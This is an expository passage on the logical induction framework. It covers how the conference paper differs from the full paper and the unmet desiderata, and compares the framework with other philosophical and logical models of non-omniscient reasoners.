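The conference paper has 15 pages and the full paper more than 125. The current text of the full paper dates from December 2020, so some differences may come from later revision. MIRI also published an abridged version of the full paper in 2016, which is not the conference paper.

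Some changes from the full paper suit the TARK audience. The title calls the problem "logical non-omniscience", the epistemic logicians' term, and a new paragraph relates the work to epistemic logic. The conference paper also renames "introspection" as "self-knowledge". In the full paper, Garrabrant and colleagues doubt whether a good reasoner must always know what she knows, since people may have knowledge that they are unaware of, but the conference paper omits this doubt.

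The larger cuts are mathematical. The conference paper omits the algorithm and all the proofs, and it sketches a trader for only two theorems, convergence and provability induction. It also omits most of the full paper's roughly 50 theorems about beliefs, so although it asserts that logical inductors satisfy all twelve desiderata, it has no theorem for four of them. For a fifth, approximate coherence, it has only a special case, provability induction.

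| Desideratum | Theorem found only in the full paper |
|---|---|
| 3. Approximate coherence | If exactly one sentence in each of a series of groups is true, the prices in the nth group on day n add up to nearly $1 for large n |
| 4. Learning of statistical patterns | If a share p of the sentences is true, in no predictable order, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to p |
| 5. Calibration | Among sentences priced near p, the share of true ones tends to about p, if it settles at all |
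| 7. Uniform non-dogmatism | For any computable list of axioms consistent with the theory, the limiting price of "the first n axioms are all true" stays above a fixed positive number |
| 9. Approximate Bayesianism | Prices conditional on ψ form a logical inductor for the theory with ψ as an extra axiom |

The calibration theorem is weaker than its name suggests. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences grouped in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where every sentence in a cluster is true if one very distant digit of π is even. A reasoner who cannot calculate the digits should price each sentence at 50 cents. But each cluster is so much larger than all the earlier ones together that the share of true sentences so far keeps swinging, and a sensible reasoner looks badly calibrated most of the time. The theorem guarantees only that this share keeps returning close to the price she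 gave.

The 10% probability for claims about distant digits of π comes from the theorem on statistical patterns. "No predictable order" means that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out sentences that are true more or less often than the rest. The theorem assumes this about the digits without proving it. It also implies that if 5% of Ramanujan's claims were false, with no pattern that an efficient rule could find, the price of a new claim would tend to 95 cents.

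The full paper defines conditional probability as the usual ratio P(φ and ψ)/P(ψ), capped at 1. The cap is necessary because early prices can be incoherent. For example, if "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents and ψ costs 1 cent, the ratio is 1,200%. The conditional prices still meet the criterion, so every theorem about logical inductors also applies to them.

### Desiderata 13 to 17

The full paper lists five more desiderata, which the conference paper leaves out.

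| Desideratum | What it asks | Result in the full paper |
|---|---|---|
| 13. Gaifman inductivity | As the reasoner sees more and more instances of a true general claim, her confidence in the claim approaches certainty | Not met |
| 14. Efficiency | The method is fast enough to use in practice | Not met |
| 15. Decision rationality | The reasoner concentrates her effort on claims that matter for a decision | Not met |
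| 16. Counterpossible questions | The reasoner gives sensible answers about what would follow from something impossible | Unclear |
| 17. Use of old evidence | A new theory gains support from explaining facts that were already known | Unclear |

Fermat's last theorem illustrates the sixteenth. In 1993, before it was proved, a mathematician could explain that if the theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. A logical inductor may have reasonable conditional beliefs like this while a proof is still far off, but no theorem guarantees it, because the limiting probability that Fermat's last theorem is false is 0. The standard example of old evidence is the slow shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers knew about long before Einstein's general relativity explained it. Logical inductors get better at finding patterns in old data, but they find new theories only by trying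 every efficient method in turn.

The conference paper's closing discussion mentions efficiency, decision-making, counterpossible questions and old evidence as drawbacks or open questions. Only Gaifman inductivity is missing completely. This is the most important omission, because even a better algorithm could not satisfy Gaifman inductivity without giving up something else on the list.

"Arithmetic is consistent" illustrates the conflict. It is the general claim that no proof in arithmetic ends in a contradiction. If it is true, the reasoner can check it for proofs of one symbol, two symbols, and so on, and Gaifman inductivity requires her confidence in the general claim to approach 100%. But arithmetic cannot prove the claim, so non-dogmatism keeps a logical inductor's limiting price for it below $1.

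The problem extends beyond logical inductors. Garrabrant and colleagues state that no reasoner can be Gaifman inductive, computably approximable and coherent in the limit all at once. They also cite a 2013 result by Will Sawin and Abram Demski that weakening the coherence requirement does not help if the reasoner is also non-dogmatic. Marcus Hutter and three co-authors had proposed a way of assigning probabilities to sentences that same year because they wanted Gaifman inductivity, but Sawin and Demski showed that no program can approximate those probabilities.

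## How does it compare with other models of non-omniscient reasoners, and does it solve the problem?

We can compare the models on one example. The number 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes. Ann has read a short program that computes this number and prints its first digit. The program would eventually stop, but probably nobody will ever see the result. How confident should Ann be that the digit is a 1?

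Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues argued in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (2016) that the only reasonable answer is about 30%. The first digits of the powers of 3 follow Benford's law, by which a share log₁₀(1 + 1/d) of them begin with the digit d, or 30.1% for a 1. Ann's number is a power of 3, and she has no quick way to get a better estimate.

A model of Ann should allow her to be unsure whether the program prints a 1. Ideally, it should also explain why 30% is a better probability for her to assign than 3% or 90%. Most of the older models allow her to be unsure but aren't designed to explain why one probability is better than another.

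### Epistemic logic

Suppose the digit is a 1. In the standard possible-worlds model, Ann knows φ as soon as she reads the program. Epistemic logicians have tried several ways to prevent this.

Kurt Konolige's 1983 model replaces possible worlds with a list of sentences and a set of deduction rules. Ann believes whatever her rules can derive from her list, so she can miss some consequences if the rules are incomplete. But if one rule lets her work out each step of the program from the step before, she can derive φ by using it repeatedly. To keep her from believing φ, the modeller has to remove a rule she can obviously follow or limit how often she may use it.

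Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern (1987) distinguished two kinds of belief. Ann believes φ implicitly if it is true in every world she can't rule out, and explicitly if she is also aware of φ. If awareness means having the sentence in mind, then asking Ann about the digit is enough to make her believe the right answer. Fagin and Halpern also allow awareness to mean being able to work the sentence out in the time available. Ann then doesn't explicitly believe φ if she can't work it out in time, but only because the modeller has stipulated her computing limits.

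Jaakko Hintikka proposed in 1975 that some of the worlds an agent can't rule out are impossible. If Ann can't rule out a world where the program prints a 2, she doesn't believe φ. It is hard to decide which impossible worlds to allow, and Skipper and Bjerring argue in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* that there is no stable compromise. If any set of sentences can be a world, Ann may believe "it is sunny and windy" without believing "it is sunny", and the model no longer represents her ability to reason. If a world must instead contain everything a person could trivially infer from its sentences, Ann is omniscient again. Each step of her program is trivial, since the state of the calculation after one step fixes its state after the next, so any world that contains the program must also contain its output.

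Dynamic logics treat inference as an event. In the logics of Fernando Velázquez-Quesada (2014) and of Philippe Balbiani, David Fernández-Duque and Emiliano Lorini (2016), an act of reasoning can add an explicit belief. Ann doesn't believe φ until she has gone through the steps. This is a natural description of her, but these logics deal only with outright belief, so they can't represent a credence of 30%.

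Unlike dynamic logics of belief, logical induction has no special operator for "knows" or "believes", because arithmetic can already express claims about the reasoner's prices, including self-referential ones. But the reasoner's updates are hard to interpret. In a dynamic logic, one can point to the inference that produced a belief. A logical inductor's price for φ changes because a search found prices that a huge mixture of traders could not exploit, and Garrabrant and colleagues concede that this mechanism is "not very transparent".

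Neither Skipper and Bjerring nor the other philosophers below who wrote between 2018 and 2026 discuss logical induction, so the comparisons with it are not theirs. Skipper and Bjerring's argument about trivial steps does not apply to the logical induction criterion, even though the criterion also uses impossible worlds, and those worlds always respect the step from "p" and "if p then q" to "q". The deductive process takes time to list the steps between the program and its output, and until it has done so, some plausible worlds remain in which the program prints a 2.

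### Relaxing the laws of probability

I. J. Good suggested in 1950 that limited reasoners should meet a weaker version of coherence, and Ian Hacking worked out one such version in 1967. He called a statement personally possible for someone if that person does not know it to be false. "The program prints a 2" is personally possible for Ann, so she doesn't have to be certain of φ. Hacking refused to add any rule that would make her draw consequences, even the step from "p" and "if p then q" to "q", because he thought such rules led back towards omniscience. As a result, Ann may give φ any probability she likes.

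Hacking hoped that a bookie who knew no more than Ann could still constrain her beliefs. Ellery Eells objected that she would count as rational whenever she had failed to notice her own incoherence. Logical induction answers this objection by including every efficient strategy among its traders, whether or not the reasoner has thought of it, so failing to notice a permanent mistake doesn't excuse it.

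Eells was also writing about the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour raised in 1980. The shift in Mercury's orbit (E) was already certain when Einstein derived it from general relativity (T) in 1915. Conditioning on E therefore leaves the probability of T unchanged, even though the derivation strongly supported the theory. Conditioning on Zhang's theorem likewise left the probability of the twin prime conjecture unchanged.

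In his 1983 solution, Daniel Garber argued that physicists had learned something new, namely that T entails E. He added a sentence "T ⊢ E" to the agent's language and treated it as a unit with no internal structure, so that the agent could be unsure of it. Suppose Pr(T) is 0.3, Pr(T ⊢ E) is 0.5 and the probability that both are true is 0.24. When the agent learns that T entails E, the probability of T rises from 0.3 to 0.24/0.5, or 0.48.

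Ann could be unsure in the same way whether the program's code entails φ. But Garber's rules do not favour any particular probability for that sentence either. Eells pointed out that the rules also still require some omniscience, since the agent must be certain of every truth that follows from the meanings of "and", "or" and "not", however long the sentence.

A logical inductor can express "T ⊢ E" as a sentence about proofs and assign it its own probability. The plain conditional "if T then E" could not replace it, because the conditional is true whenever E is, so a reasoner already certain of E learns nothing from it. It is unclear whether the probability of T would rise by a sensible amount when the inductor learned that T ⊢ E.

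### Two partial results from 2016

In April 2016, MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* announced separate solutions to two parts of the problem.

*Inductive Coherence*, by Garrabrant, Benya Fallenstein, Abram Demski and Nate Soares, is about logical relationships between claims. Suppose the algorithm assigns probabilities to two claims about each program in a series of slow programs, "it prints a 1" and "it prints a 2". The two probabilities eventually add up to at most 1, even when the algorithm has not yet proved that the claims exclude each other. This property would not help Ann choose between 5% and 95% for φ.

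*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, is about frequencies. Its algorithm predicts the results of large computations from those of smaller ones. The earlier Benford paper by Garrabrant and colleagues describes a similar algorithm. To assign φ a probability, that algorithm looks for a simple class of sentences that includes φ, then checks whether any fast program can pick out a subset with a noticeably different proportion of true sentences. If none can, it uses the proportion for the whole class. Ann would arrive at 30% this way, but the algorithm is not designed to obey the laws of probability, even in the limit.

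MIRI reported that the methods for one part of the problem did not seem to help with the other, and that the two solutions looked hard to combine. Logical induction, which followed later that year, has both properties. Suppose the numbers 3↑ⁿ3, with n arrows, also follow Benford's law, and no efficient rule can find a pattern in their first digits. Then the price on day n of "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" tends to 30 cents, and the prices for the nine possible digits tend to add up to a dollar. None of the earlier models gives both results, and that is a good reason to take the claim of a partial solution seriously.

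### Omniscience in the limit

One objection is that logical induction only postpones omniscience. The price of φ converges to $0 or $1, and in the limit every theorem has a price of $1.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, explain why probabilities that exist only in the limit may be of little use. The philosopher Hilary Putnam demanded that any theory of inductive reasoning have a language rich enough for science and probabilities that are accessible, ideally computable. Mercier and colleagues prove that these demands conflict if every theorem of arithmetic must have probability 1 and if, when two sentences provably exclude each other, the probability that either is true must be the sum of their probabilities.

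If the probabilities were computable, a program could go through the sentences of arithmetic one at a time and keep either each sentence or its negation, choosing one that has a positive probability together with everything kept so far. At least one of them always does, so the program would never get stuck. It would produce a complete and consistent set of answers to the questions of arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

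The best available probabilities are therefore limit-computable. A program can produce estimates that converge on the right number, but we can't tell at any stage how far off the estimate is, or even whether it is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues write that "a miss here is as good as a mile". They contrast this with large-sample statistics, where scientists rely on long-run results because they know roughly how fast the estimates improve.

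The limiting prices of a logical inductor are probabilities of this kind, so the criticism applies to them. The best reply is that the reasoner never has to use them. Her beliefs on day n are that day's prices, which a program can compute. The impossibility result doesn't affect these prices, since they may give a theorem less than probability 1. Mercier and colleagues end by saying they don't know how to define a computable probability function that learns logically, and a logical inductor's daily prices are a natural candidate. This reply is convincing, provided that the daily prices are reasonable.

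### Beliefs on a particular day

The criterion does not guarantee that they are, because it allows any prices on finitely many days. Ann could give φ a probability of 99% every day for the next million years. She could also think "it is sunny and windy" more likely than "it is sunny" for just as long. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, count that second belief as irrational by everyday standards, which rule out some beliefs without requiring omniscience.

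One might try to repair the criterion by requiring Ann to respect all obvious entailments every day. Elga and Rayo show why this fails. Let A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ be the lines of a long argument, where each line obviously entails the next. If Ann respects every step, then

Pr(A₁) ≤ Pr(A₂) ≤ … ≤ Pr(Aₙ),

so she also respects the entailment from A₁ to Aₙ, which may be far from obvious. A single set of probabilities can't respect all the obvious steps and miss the distant consequences. In defence of logical induction, one can say that it avoids this trap by leaving each individual day free, and requiring only that the reasoner doesn't go on making exploitable mistakes forever.

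Some other ways out of the trap do constrain what Ann believes today. Skipper and Bjerring describe an agent by the number n of inference steps she can perform. If A leads to B within n steps and she gives A probability x, then some n-step piece of reasoning would bring her probability for B to at least x. Two such inferences in a row may take 2n steps, so the requirement doesn't always extend to a chain of them. With n = 1,000, Ann can get from "it is sunny and windy" to "it is sunny", but not from the program to its output.

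Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, revives Hacking's idea and applies it only to claims that a person is considering, or ought to be. He rejects the common defence that omniscience is an ideal of rationality. Calculating every consequence of her beliefs would make someone an ideally fast calculator, he argues, but not more rational. His rules for how a person should revise her probabilities through reasoning depend on what she is in a position to know. Ann is in a position to know that exactly one of the nine digits is right, so when she considers all nine, she should adjust her probabilities until they add up to 1.

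Both accounts can be used to criticize Ann's beliefs today, which the logical induction criterion can't. But neither account explains why 30% is the right probability for φ. Ann could give each digit a probability of one ninth and still satisfy Dogramaci's rule.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) applies a version of the market test to language models at a single moment, and credits logical induction with the idea of limited traders. A model passes at level (k, ε) if no trader who bets on at most k logically linked claims, and trades at most one share in total, can guarantee a profit above ε. The test tolerates small errors, so a model's confidence can fall a little at each step of a long argument, and the model can pass without being omniscient.

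### Deciding what to think about

Logical induction is a theory of belief and doesn't cover how to act. Elga and Rayo illustrate the gap with a story in which Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Dr Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson notices that Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note within reach. Looking at the note is obviously reasonable. But in standard decision theory Watson is already certain of the answer, so looking isn't worth even a slight effort.

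Market prices could help here. If Watson gives the most likely answer a probability of 50%, reading the note doubles his chance of survival. But the criterion doesn't supply a rule for turning prices into choices, and it doesn't guarantee that his prices will be sensible by noon.

Elga and Rayo's own theory gives a person several sets of probabilities, each for a different kind of situation. Their example is someone stuck on a crossword clue that needs a six-letter word ending in MT. She knows how to spell "dreamt" and could use the word in an essay, but she can't access that knowledge while looking at the blank squares. Each set is coherent about facts about the world, but includes only the obvious logical facts about the sentences she is attending to. In their theory, thinking means turning to another part of the problem, which makes more of these logical facts available.

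On this account, what to think about next is a choice like any other, and a rational person picks the option with the highest expected utility. When Moriarty offers Watson a £5 bet that pays £100 if a complicated sentence is true, Watson can work through the sentence's parts, discover that it contradicts itself, and decline. Elga and Rayo acknowledge that this could lead to a regress, because deciding how long to deliberate also takes deliberation.

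Nothing in a logical inductor plays this role. The known algorithm runs every trader on its list, whether or not any decision depends on the sentences they trade. A possible defence comes from Skipper and Bjerring, whose own model Francesco Berto and Mark Jago criticise for showing what an agent can infer but not what she should infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that a formal theory doesn't have to specify which inferences to make, any more than it has to specify which evidence to collect, and that an agent who drew every conclusion within reach would fill her mind with trivialities. This is a fair defence of logical induction as a theory of belief, but it is less helpful to Garrabrant and colleagues because decision rationality is one of their own desiderata.

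### Storing and retrieving information

In *Logical omniscience* (2026), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argued that most discussions overlook the central problem of how agents store information and retrieve it when they need it. He gives the example of making a chess move that lets his opponent force checkmate in two. He had failed to put together facts he already knew about where every piece could go, so an explanation of the mistake would tell him nothing new.

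Schwarz doubts that impossible worlds help explain this. If he gave some credence to an impossible situation in which his move was safe, perhaps the opponent's bishop couldn't move in that situation, or its move was no threat, but neither describes what he was thinking. He finds theories that give a person several sets of beliefs more promising, though still too crude. A player may easily combine two or three facts but fail with seven or eight, and the theories he knows of don't account for that.

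Schwarz's objection to impossible worlds has little force against logical induction, which uses them only to value the traders' holdings, so we don't have to suppose that Ann is picturing a world where 3↑↑↑3 begins with a 2. His point about retrieval is more serious, because a list of prices records how confident Ann is in φ, but not why she might remember Benford's law when someone asks about powers of 3 and forget it when someone shows her the program. Schwarz isn't sure that any general theory could explain this, because such failures may depend on details of a particular mind that follow no simple pattern.
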